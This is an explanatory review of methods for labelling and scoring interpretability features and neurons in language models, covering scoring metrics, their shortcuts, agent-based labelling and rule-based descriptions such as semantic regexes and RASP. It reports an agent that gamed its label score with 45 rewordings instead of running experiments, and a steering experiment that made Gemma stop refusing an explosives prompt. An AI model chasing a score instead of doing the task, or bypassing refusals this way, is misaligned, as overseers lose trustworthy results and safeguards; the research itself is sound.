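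Detection hardly penalises the broad label, because few of the passages that don't activate the feature contain "stop". EleutherAI acknowledges that random passages are a weak test of precision, and suggests using passages that activate similar features as a harder test. Simulation has the same weakness. Clarity penalises the broad label but not the narrow one, because every passage written from the narrow label activates the feature. Purity is low for both labels, so telling them apart also requires the clarity score.

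Low purity can also mean that the feature responds to several unrelated things. A broad label can have high purity if the sample has few passages that would show the label is too broad. Puri and colleagues found a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". The label's responsiveness and purity were high, but its clarity was low because most sentences about belts don't use the expression.

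Puri and colleagues also compared labels for neurons in Gemma-2-2B with labels for features from a dictionary trained on the same model. The feature labels had higher average purity (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Clarity fell further, to 0.46, when the dictionary had about 65,000 features instead of 16,000. They suspect that larger dictionaries divide concepts so finely that the resulting features are hard for explainer models to describe precisely.

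Paulo and colleagues found that labels tended to be concise but too narrow when the explainer model was given only the strongest activations, and could be too broad when it was given examples from the whole range of activations. They recommend using more than one score, partly because the scores fail in different ways. For example, a label that names the right tokens but not the right context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

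Detection and fuzzing became popular partly because they cost less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B would cost about $600 to $700 by either method, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. They also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted the text. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

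### Labels for what a feature does

Most of these scores test whether a label predicts when a feature fires. Steering-based faithfulness tests its effect on the model's output instead:

faithfulness = (highest share of outputs with the concept − share when the feature is off) / (1 − share when the feature is off),

with negative values set to zero. If the concept appears in 10% of outputs with the feature off and in 40% at the most effective strength, the score is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33.

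Puri and colleagues found average faithfulness scores of about 0.17 for dictionary features and 0.01 for neurons. A label with a low score may still be correct, since a single neuron may have too little influence to change the text noticeably. A correct label also gets no credit under the formula if the feature suppresses a concept. Labels based on the tokens that a feature promotes had the highest faithfulness, 0.29, but the lowest clarity, because they don't describe what activates the feature.

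Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. For such cases, they developed a score that measures how much more easily a language model can predict the label after reading text produced with the feature turned up. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this measure, so a low fuzzing score can mean that the explainer model described the feature's inputs when it should have described its effects.

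### High scores for inaccurate labels

The 300 neuron labels that Huang and colleagues tested all had simulation scores of at least 0.8, but they were often inaccurate. To show how an inaccurate label can score well, they describe a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong for one of the two strings it covers, but a simulation test would reveal this only if a test passage contained "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the test's five random passages does is only about 0.5%.

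Among these 300 labels, those with higher simulation scores were not more accurate. The correlation between the score and F1, which combines precision and recall, was −0.1. All the scores were high, so the score might still separate good labels from terrible ones. But Puri and colleagues found something similar across a wider range of scores in Llama-3.1-8B. The 10% of labels with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average in clarity and responsiveness, and worse in purity.

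### Random networks can score as well as trained ones

Even an accurate label may reveal nothing about what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled a sample of 100 features from each dictionary and scored the labels. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, the model was trained but the dictionaries were close to random.

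The fuzzing results for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model but differed more clearly in small models such as Pythia-70M. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which removed any consistent link between text and activations. Scores then fell to nearly chance, so the test was working.

The likely explanation is that a random network partly preserves the simple structure already in text. A word's starting vector is the same wherever the word appears, so a feature that responds to that word can still be found after several layers with random weights. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they continued to respond to one or a few.

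A label such as "the word stop" can therefore be correct and earn a high score even if training did not produce the feature. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same evaluation on a random network and measuring how abstract the features are.

### Scores that depend on the setup

Researchers often compare dictionaries by their average label scores, even when different groups used different text or explainer models. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much such choices matter. They scored features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one factor at a time: the text corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer model, or the wording of the label.

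They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

intraclass correlation = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature).

A value near 1 means a feature gets about the same score each time. A value near 0 means its score is mostly noise, or the features hardly differ in quality. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. In each cell, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

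| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Drawing different examples was enough to make most scores inconsistent. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, while the type of dictionary accounted for less than 7%. Detection was the most stable overall. Fuzzing was unreliable in every condition, and its scores changed even when only the wording of the label changed. This is hard to reconcile with Paulo and colleagues' study, in which fuzzing scores agreed well with human ratings.

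Some changes in score between corpora are legitimate, since a feature may respond to different things in Wikipedia and in computer code. But scores also changed between the Pile and C4, two large collections of general text. The ten features with the best simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the top ten on C4 less than chance would predict.

Average scores were much steadier than the scores of individual features, so they don't reveal this problem. An average over many features may still help compare dictionaries if the rest of the setup is identical, but picking the "most interpretable" features from a single run is much riskier.

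### Passing the test without the label

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that a trivial program could beat language models on some of these tests without using the label. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, stored fuzzing tests for a GPT-2 small dictionary. The site cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which usually put that activation on the ninth token. The ninth token was almost always marked in the activating passages and almost never marked in the others.

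Across 500 features, a rule that answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, and a rule that only counted the marks reached 0.969. The language models that had scored the same passages averaged 0.838. Chen reconstructed the marks from Neuronpedia's code because the site had not stored them. If the marks in the non-activating passages were at random positions instead, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880.

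The OpenAI neuron data has a different shortcut, because it lists the five most strongly activating passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 for every other token gave an average correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. To show why such a crude prediction can do so well, Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂.

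Here r_w is the correlation within passages and r_b is the correlation between passage averages. The share of variance that lies between passages is η² for the true activations and η̂² for the predictions. If a prediction is the same for every token in a passage, η̂ is 1, the within-passage term is zero, and the score is r_b · η. Predicting each passage's true average activation for all its tokens makes r_b equal 1, so the score is η, which averaged 0.288 on OpenAI's data. That would beat GPT-4 without using any information about which words activate the neuron.

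These results show that a scorer can get a high score without using the label, but they don't show that language models do so. GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages. In the few fuzzing examples where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely agreed with it. Chen also used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, to score 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages and on passages cut at random positions. The average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the randomly cut ones, although the passages also differed in length and composition. The two rankings of features were fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The evidence of a problem is therefore clearer for the level of the scores than for the ranking, though a test with 49 features and one scorer can't rule out errors in the ranking.

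The shortcut is more dangerous when someone trains a scorer on such data. Chen trained a small model, with 22.7 million parameters, to predict activations from a label and a Neuronpedia passage, but most of its apparent skill at reading labels came from how the passages had been cut. The model scored 0.526 on new features, while a version trained with blank labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On passages cut at random positions, the model trained with labels scored only 0.193.

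Chen recommends cutting passages at random positions and reporting the best score that a rule can reach without the label. Shuffling labels between features is another useful control. On the randomly cut passages, shuffling lowered Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.194 to 0.019, so labels do help predict activations even without the position shortcut. For fuzzing, Chen proposes marking activating and non-activating passages in the same pattern, but has not yet tested this.

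### Agents that form and test hypotheses

A person investigating a feature normally guesses what it detects, tries new examples and revises the guess. OpenAI reported in 2023 that labels scored better when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised the label after seeing how the neuron responded. Atkinson and Feucht describe a later agent, MAIA, that tests ideas about image networks by generating and editing images. For artificial units with known functions, people clearly preferred MAIA's labels to those of an earlier one-step method.

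*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a similar system for language models. One agent looks for features that distinguish groups of prompts, and another tries to explain them. The second agent starts with a label, writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the model. It scores the label on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing, and uses the failures to write a better label.

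One Gemma feature was originally labeled as being about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it responds to informal French phrasing. For another feature, labels about computer code and medical research did about equally well, so the agent reported that the feature was polysemantic instead of choosing one.

A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weak evidence for Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's conclusion that revision consistently helps, because each original label was compared with up to four revised ones. If all five labels were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude were close to that, and the result for GPT-4o mini was below it. A fairer test would compare only the final label with the original, on new examples.

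The ranking could also easily favor a vague label over a precise one. Its version of fuzzing marks one or two random tokens in an activating passage and raises the label's score if a language model classifies them as the cause of the activation. The ranking also does not normally test the feature's effect on the model. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested this separately for a direction linked to prompts about explosives. Reversing the direction made Gemma-2-2B stop refusing one such prompt, but the model still refused an unrelated harmful request.

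Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent with Delphi, the open-source pipeline that Paulo and colleagues released. Their project was part of the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme and was published on the forum LessWrong. They first checked Delphi's labels for 50 Gemma-2-2B features by hand and judged 19 (38%) inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the output, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

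Their agent, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, could look at weaker activations, test its own examples, steer the model and check its score. Interpretability researchers also wrote labels for the same features, with access to Neuronpedia's tools. These are the average scores on 27 features:

| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
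| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The embedding score measures whether a small model places the label closer to activating passages than to others. The agent did no better than Delphi overall, although it fixed some of Delphi's mistakes. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, whereas Paulo and colleagues estimated that their pipeline could label a million features for $200.

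Access to the score seems to have made the agent worse at investigating. For one feature, it tried 45 rewordings of the label to gain two percentage points, without running any more experiments. It rarely used steering, because describing a feature's effect on the output did not improve detection or fuzzing scores. A simple script, which tried several labelling strategies and kept the one with the best score, beat both the agent and Delphi.

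### Why did the experts score worst?

One example suggests a problem with the scoring, though the experts' labels may also have been less accurate than they seemed. Delphi labeled one feature "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Any passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the expert's, so a scorer that applied both correctly should have found at least as many activating passages with the expert's label. It would have made many more false alarms only if "thus far" or "to date" were common in the non-activating passages, which is unlikely, so the scorer probably misapplied the expert's label.

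Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the qualifications in careful labels confuse scorers. More than 98% of a feature's activations are weaker than the clean top examples, and often much noisier. The experts tried to account for these weaker activations and to describe effects on the output, but neither raised their scores. For a feature that predicts words about applications, the expert's description of the effect on the output scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. The small gap on the embedding score suggests that the experts had usually identified the right subject.

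Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the results are weak evidence of a ceiling on label scores, because many dictionary features may have no accurate one-sentence description. That may be true of some features, but low human scores don't show where the ceiling is, and the script's success shows that Delphi had not reached it. The comparison is also small, and Parkhamchuk and Payne chose the criteria by which they judged the experts' labels better. Earlier comparisons had different results. People beat GPT-4 in OpenAI's 2023 tests, and Paulo and colleagues found human labels about as good as those from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

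Detection and fuzzing measure how well a particular language model can use a label, so the scores depend on the scorer as well as on the label's accuracy. A stronger scorer might apply complicated labels more reliably, but it would still have to guess what a vague one means. For example, more than 30% of GPT-4's neuron labels contain the vague phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language, and *Semantic Regexes* pursues a similar idea with structured labels.

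## Can a feature be described by rules instead of sentences?

A rule in a fixed notation leaves less room for interpretation than a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items". If the notation is strict enough, a program can apply the rule without a language model. However, it is hard to find a notation that is this strict and can still describe what features respond to.

### Graphs of exact tokens

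Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, used the strictest notation, patterns of exact tokens. They studied a six-layer transformer whose activation function discourages many neurons from firing at once, which makes its neurons easier to interpret than most. For each neuron, their program took ten strongly activating passages and went through four steps:

1. Find the token with the strongest activation and remove everything before it. Then restore the earlier tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half its original value.
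2. Replace each remaining token with a blank one. If the activation falls far enough, mark that token as important context.
3. Ask DistilBERT, a small language model, for likely substitutes for each important token, and keep those that preserve at least half the activation.
4. Merge the patterns into a tree that starts at the activating token and works backwards through its context, with wildcards in place of unimportant tokens.

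The tree can then predict the neuron's activation on any text. For example, one neuron in the fifth layer activates only when the token "idae", which ends family names such as Gekkonidae, appears somewhere before the words "category: reptiles".

The average F1 on ten other passages per neuron was 0.68 in the first layer but only 0.37 in the last. A simple list of the tokens that had activated each neuron scored lower, at 0.53 in the first layer and 0.27 in the last. Requiring an exact match to the five preceding tokens gave a precision of 0.97 in the first layer but a recall of 0.13. Neurons in later layers tend to need more context and to respond to ideas that many different tokens can express. Foote and colleagues suggest matching concepts instead of exact tokens.

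The graphs have a clear advantage over sentences because a program can search and compare them. A search for tokens that appeared both as context and as activating tokens found a neuron that fires on repeated sequences of almost any kind. Comparing every pair of graphs revealed 60 pairs of neurons with more than 90% overlap, including two in different layers with identical graphs. Polysemantic neurons are also easy to spot, because their graphs often consist of separate pieces. One such graph had separate pieces for a Dutch phrase, an English phrase and a Swedish phrase.

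### A small language for features

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed a notation that includes concepts. They based it on regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. It has three basic components and a modifier for context:

| Component | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
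| Field | `[:field color:]` | Members of the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "Green" in "Green Party" but not in "green apple" |

The language can also express patterns that directly follow one another, alternative patterns and optional parts. Boggust and colleagues manually examined thousands of features on Neuronpedia to decide what the language needed. They added a component when it captured a recurring pattern and kept the language easy to read, and they stopped once they could describe every feature they had examined. GPT-4o-mini writes each description in this language, and the features come from sparse autoencoders.

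One GPT-2 feature fires on times followed by "p.m." The abbreviation is the same in every example, so it becomes a symbol. The hour varies but is always a time, so it becomes a field. The time comes directly before the abbreviation, and the examples need no common topic, so the full description is `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. An explainer model's ordinary-English description of the same feature was "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format". One person who read this took it to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m."

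Boggust and colleagues compared their descriptions with two kinds of sentences, also written by GPT-4o-mini. They tested 100 features per layer from three dictionaries, one for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma-2-2B. The scores below are averages for GPT-2, and the lengths cover all three dictionaries.

| Measure | Sentence from 5 examples | Sentence from 20 examples | Semantic regex from 10 examples |
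|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Responsiveness | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Purity | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Steering-based faithfulness | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Median length in characters | 55 | 139 | 41 |

They conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as sentences. This is roughly true of the shorter sentences, but the longer ones scored higher than the regexes on every measure for GPT-2, and on everything except clarity for the larger Gemma dictionary. The gap in purity was between 0.12 and 0.19. The scorer may partly explain the regexes' lower scores, since GPT-4o-mini had to learn the notation from a brief description and sometimes misread it. However, when GPT-4o both wrote and scored the descriptions for a sample of GPT-2 features, the longer sentences still led on all five measures tested, and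 the shorter ones beat the regexes on everything except clarity. The regexes are much more compact than the longer sentences, but they seem somewhat less accurate.

Semantic regexes are also more consistent. When GPT-4o-mini described the same feature from different random samples of its activating text, it produced identical regexes 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the shorter sentences and 0% for the longer ones. The comparison favours short descriptions, because two long sentences can mean the same thing without matching word for word. Still, identical wording is useful because it lets a simple program find duplicate features. In Gemma, two features in different layers had the same regex, `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, but different sentence labels, "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers".

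Researchers can also use this structure to compare layers by counting components. In a larger sample of 1,000 features per layer, descriptions of features in later layers had more components and relied more on fields, which agrees with what Foote and colleagues found for neurons.

To see whether people could use the notation, Boggust and colleagues recruited 24 AI experts from their own organisation. Each expert read descriptions of six features, three written as regexes and three as sentences. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one similar phrase that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the similar one. Regexes did as well as or better than the longer sentences for 9 of the 12 features. The sentence for an "expected to" feature mentioned anticipation, so one participant thought the feature would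 ignore the phrase when it was only being discussed. But for a feature that responds to days of the week, the regex led people to write just "Monday", which barely activated it, while the sentence led them to write fuller text. On average only about six people saw each description, and the researchers chose features for which both descriptions were accurate, so the study shows little about how often either format misleads people.

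The notation is less strict than it looks, because a program can check a symbol but deciding whether a word belongs to a field takes judgment. For example, `[:field musician:]` described a feature that fires on names such as Taylor Swift, yet most people would expect the rule to match "guitarist" too. The language also has no way to write "not", although Mu and Andreas's formulas for image units could include it. The lack of "not" may result from how Boggust and colleagues developed the language. They looked for recurring patterns in text that activates features, and such text does not show which words would have prevented the activation.

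### Deriving rules from attention

Friedman and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the arithmetic of an attention head instead of from examples. At position t, the head's output is

y(t) = Σ a(t, i) · V x(i),

where the sum covers every position i up to t, x(i) is the input vector at position i, and V is a learned matrix. The number a(t, i) is the share of attention that position t gives to position i. Two more learned matrices, Q and K, determine these shares:

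a(t, i) = exp[s(t, i)] / Σ exp[s(t, j)], with s(t, i) = (Q x(t)) · (K x(i)).

The sum in the denominator runs over all positions j up to t, so the shares always add up to 1.

With a feature dictionary, each input vector becomes approximately x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. A second dictionary, trained on the head's output, supplies the feature to be explained, whose encoder reads the output along a direction u. Substituting the first dictionary into the formulas gives two kinds of score:

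- value score of k = (V dₖ) · u
- attention score of q and k = (Q d_q) · (K dₖ)

The value score is how much input feature k raises the output feature when the head attends to it. The attention score is how strongly feature q at the current token draws attention to feature k at an earlier token. Both scores depend only on the weights, so they are the same for every text. The text determines how strong each input feature is and where it occurs.

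Three types of rule follow from these scores:

- A **skip-gram rule** has the form "[k] … [q] activates u". It applies when k has a positive value score and q draws attention to k. Any text can come between them.
- An **absence rule** involves a distractor, a feature that draws more attention than k but has a negative value score. The output feature then fires on "[k] … [q]" only if the distractor is absent.
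- A **counting rule** depends on how often something occurs. Suppose each "games" in a text has a weight of 1 in the attention formula and everything else has a total weight of 4. One occurrence gets 1/5 of the attention, two get 2/6 and three get 3/7, so the output rises with the count. Friedman and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that tends to behave like this.

One feature in GPT-2 small's first layer fires on "then" in sentences such as "If you want to take the risk, then". The input feature for "If" has a value score of 0.139 and an attention score with "then" of 0.132, which multiply to 0.0183. The next key feature, "Both", has a value score of 0.108 and a best attention score of 0.076, which multiply to 0.0082. The "If … then" rule scores more than twice as high as the best rule for "Both", and it accounts for most of the behaviour that Friedman and colleagues observed. The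 product only ranks the rules, because the actual effect also depends on how strong the input features are and what else competes for attention.

To test such rules on a larger scale, the researchers trained a dictionary on every attention head in GPT-2 small and sampled 100 features from each. For each feature, they took the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each of those, the 100 features that would draw the most attention to it. They then ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by estimating from a small set of texts how much each pair affected the output. A feature's description lists its highest-ranked pairs and predicts that the feature will fire if any of them is present.

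About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Ranking by estimated effect gave higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision. Features in later layers needed more rules and were still harder to predict. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test was a weak check on precision because its negative examples were random passages.

### What examples leave out

Another first-layer feature fires on "com" at the end of web addresses, but much less if the text contains "twitter". The key feature is "://", with a value score of 0.119 and an attention score of 0.079. "Twitter" has a value score near zero (−0.007) but a higher attention score (0.097).

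Suppose the feature for "com" has a strength of 6, the features for "://" and "twitter" each have a strength of 5, and no other token matters. Without "twitter", all the attention goes to "://", and the output is 5 × 0.119 = 0.60. With "twitter" present, s is 30 × 0.079 = 2.37 for "://" and 30 × 0.097 = 2.91 for "twitter", so "://" gets only 37% of the attention. The output falls to 5 × (0.37 × 0.119 − 0.63 × 0.007) = 0.20. Almost all of this drop comes from the lost attention rather than the negative value score.

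The most strongly activating passages would contain various web addresses, so an explainer model given them would probably produce the label "the end of a URL". Nothing in those passages would suggest an exception for Twitter. Random passages where the feature is inactive would not help much either, since few contain a web address, let alone one from Twitter. The label would get high scores despite being wrong in a predictable set of cases. An agent that tests its own examples could discover the exception, but only if it happened to try a Twitter link.

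Friedman and colleagues tested distractors by changing the input. For first-layer features, they found the word that most activates each distractor and added one to four copies of it to the start of passages that matched the skip-gram rule. The more copies they added, the weaker the output feature became on average. Any added word takes some attention, so a comparison with neutral words would show more clearly how much of the effect is specific to the distractor.

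It is less clear how common absence rules are. Friedman and colleagues give three different figures for the share of features with distractors: over a quarter, over a third and a majority. The lower figures may refer to the first layer, since distractors become more common in later layers. In ordinary text, only 5% to 25% of the passages that match a skip-gram rule also contain its distractor, so a real exception can have little effect on an average score.

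These rules depend on several simplifications. Each rule uses one feature per token, although attention depends on the sum over all pairs of features. For example, a head might respond to "If … then" only when the words are close together, so its rule would also need features for position. The search also assumes that the features that attract attention are the ones with high value scores. This assumption fails for a head that finds the previous token by its position and then copies its meaning. A rule has an obvious interpretation only in the first layer, where each input vector corresponds to a token. In later layers, the inputs are features that need their own explanations, and tracing them back to tokens requires ignoring or approximating the MLP blocks.

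### Reading tokens from the weights

A transcoder makes some of this easier, because it replaces an MLP block with features whose connections are fixed. The effect of an earlier feature on a later one is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, used these products to describe features without a text dataset or an explainer model. Their method, WeightLens, has three steps:

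1. Compare the feature's encoder direction with the starting vector of every token, and keep the tokens whose match is unusually strong.
2. Find earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens from their descriptions.
3. Run each candidate token through the model, and keep only those that activate the feature.

A standard language tool then merges different forms of the same word. The third step matters because a strong connection between weights may have no effect in practice.

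WeightLens describes a feature with a list of tokens, so it works only for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. It produced a description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, context-independent features were least common in the middle layers. WeightLens descriptions generally scored higher than activation-based labels on clarity and responsiveness but lower on purity, which suggests that many features also respond to contexts the token list omits. Features that WeightLens could not describe tended to have poor activation-based labels too, so many of them may be hard to explain with either method.

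In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) applied a similar idea to sparse autoencoders. They tested whether the ten tokens each feature promotes most were similar in spelling and meaning, and whether the effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B passed, including one that promotes "your" in several languages. The exact share depends on the cut-offs Liu and Deng chose, but an intervention supports the distinction. In 88% to 100% of pairs in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing a feature that passed changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature that failed.

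They also found that in Llama-3.1-8B, features in the first layers often match coherent groups of input tokens but hardly ever promote coherent groups of output tokens. In the last layers the reverse is true, so a rule about inputs is often the wrong kind of description for a late feature.

For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed a second method, CircuitLens. It starts from activating passages, as ordinary labelling does, but traces which earlier tokens contributed to the activation through attention and hides the rest. It then groups passages in which the same features and heads contributed, so an explainer model can describe each group separately. One Gemma feature fires on many words with little in common. The tokens that contributed to it showed that each word referred to something already mentioned or marked by a word such as "the" or "this". Another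 feature fires on the word "on" and certain verbs, but tracing its effect showed that it mainly helps the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

CircuitLens still relies on a language model to write the final description, and its results depend on the text it starts from. Its best descriptions came from a dataset of 2.3 billion tokens, but descriptions from only 24 million tokens were competitive and sometimes beat activation-based labels from the larger dataset.

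### Threshold rules for weather and fire

Rules are even more useful when neither a person nor a language model can interpret the inputs by looking at them. In *SAE-Xplainers*, Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues (2026) studied models that forecast fires eight days ahead or detect tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air. The inputs are maps of variables such as humidity and rainfall. A highlighted patch on such a map shows where a feature is active but not what it responds to.

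Porta and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 4,096 features, of which only four could be active on any patch of the map. For each feature, a standard algorithm called Skope-Rules then learned a set of rules from the input variables. Each rule is a list of threshold conditions that must all hold, such as humidity below one value and temperature above another. Each rule that holds adds its weight to a total, and the description predicts that the feature is active if the total exceeds 0.5. Both the features and the rules are learned, but a person can read the rules.

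Porta and colleagues took their negative examples from inactive patches near the active ones, so that the rules had to use local conditions. If the negative examples had come from all over the world, a rule for a feature active only in the Amazon could have succeeded by detecting the Amazon.

The short rules predicted whether features were active with about 93% accuracy for fires and 85% for storms. Using the dictionary's features instead of the underlying model's own neurons raised accuracy by 22 percentage points for fires and 9 for storms. Storm features depended more on their surroundings. Adding information about other patches that the model attended to improved the simplest storm rules by 13 points, but the simplest fire rules by only 3.

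These figures would be worse on complete maps. With four of 4,096 features active on each patch, the average feature is inactive on 99.9% of patches. A rule that wrongly fired on 1% of those would produce about ten false positives for every real activation.

Porta and colleagues also checked the rules against what scientists know about fires. Among the 100 features most specific to fire, 46% of the rule sets included an established risk condition, such as dry air or low rainfall, and only 2% included the opposite. For the model's neurons, the figures were 33% and 16%. This agreement makes the rules more plausible, but it doesn't prove they are faithful, since a model can make good forecasts for the wrong reasons. A better test would be to intervene, for example by raising the humidity on a map until a rule no longer holds and checking whether the feature switches off.

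### Are a hundred rules still an explanation?

Few people could take in the 100 rules that Friedman and colleagues needed for most features. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) warns that lists of more than about ten rules can be surprisingly daunting. The domain experts in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) never explored more than two input variables at once.

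*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) questions the common assumption that people prefer shorter rules, and argues that longer ones can sometimes seem more plausible. It also matters whether the rules interact. *Visualizing Rule Sets* cites a study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people understood independent if-then rules faster and more accurately than chains of "if, then, else". Skip-gram rules are independent. One of Friedman and colleagues' features has a long list that pairs "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" with words such as "cruise" and "seat", and most readers would quickly see that it is about cars. Absence rules break this independence, because a single distractor can override many other rules on the list.

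A shorter list would be easier to read but less accurate, and inaccuracy can also prevent people from understanding a model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw explanations of a model that classified time series and then tried to state its rule. Fourteen people succeeded when the explanations were 100% correct, 17 at 85%, 4 at 70%, and 2 at 55%. These explanations highlighted parts of a graph, so the results may not carry over to lists of rules, but they suggest that leaving out a few rare rules does much less harm than leaving out many.

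Replacing tokens with concepts can shorten a list while losing less. The car feature might need only two fields with a gap between them, although semantic regexes would first need a symbol for the gap. This won't work for every feature. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) measures, in bits, how widely the influence on a feature spreads across the preceding text. A Gemma-2-2B feature for the name "Robert" has a typical value of 1.0, equivalent to an even spread over two tokens. A feature for the order of events has a value of 3.9, equivalent to about 15 tokens, so a rule about a pair of tokens is unlikely to describe such a feature well.

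A person rarely needs the whole list at once, though. A program can store all 100 rules, search them and find texts on which they make wrong predictions. For a given passage, it can show only the rules that match. To explain why the feature fired on "then", it could show the rule "If … then", which the reader could check by deleting "If".

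## Can a head or a circuit be written out as a program?

Most of the rules described so far predict when a single unit is active, but a program can describe several steps of a computation. It can also run in place of the part of the network it describes. This allows a strict test of faithfulness, because substituting a correct program should leave the network's output unchanged.

### A programming language for transformers

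Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a language called RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Each variable holds one value per position in the input, such as the token at that position. There are three main operations:

- **Select** compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. The result corresponds to an attention pattern.
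- **Aggregate** averages the values at the marked positions, as an attention head does.
- **Elementwise operations** change the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does.

In RASP, `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` marks every pair of positions with the same token. Counting the marks for each position in "hello" gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, because "l" occurs twice. To reverse "hey", `select` pairs each position with the position equally far from the other end, and `aggregate` copies the letter from the paired position. RASP has no loops that run longer for some inputs than for others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

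A RASP program shows one way a transformer could do a task, but a trained transformer may do it differently. People also have to know how to program the task, and Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP.

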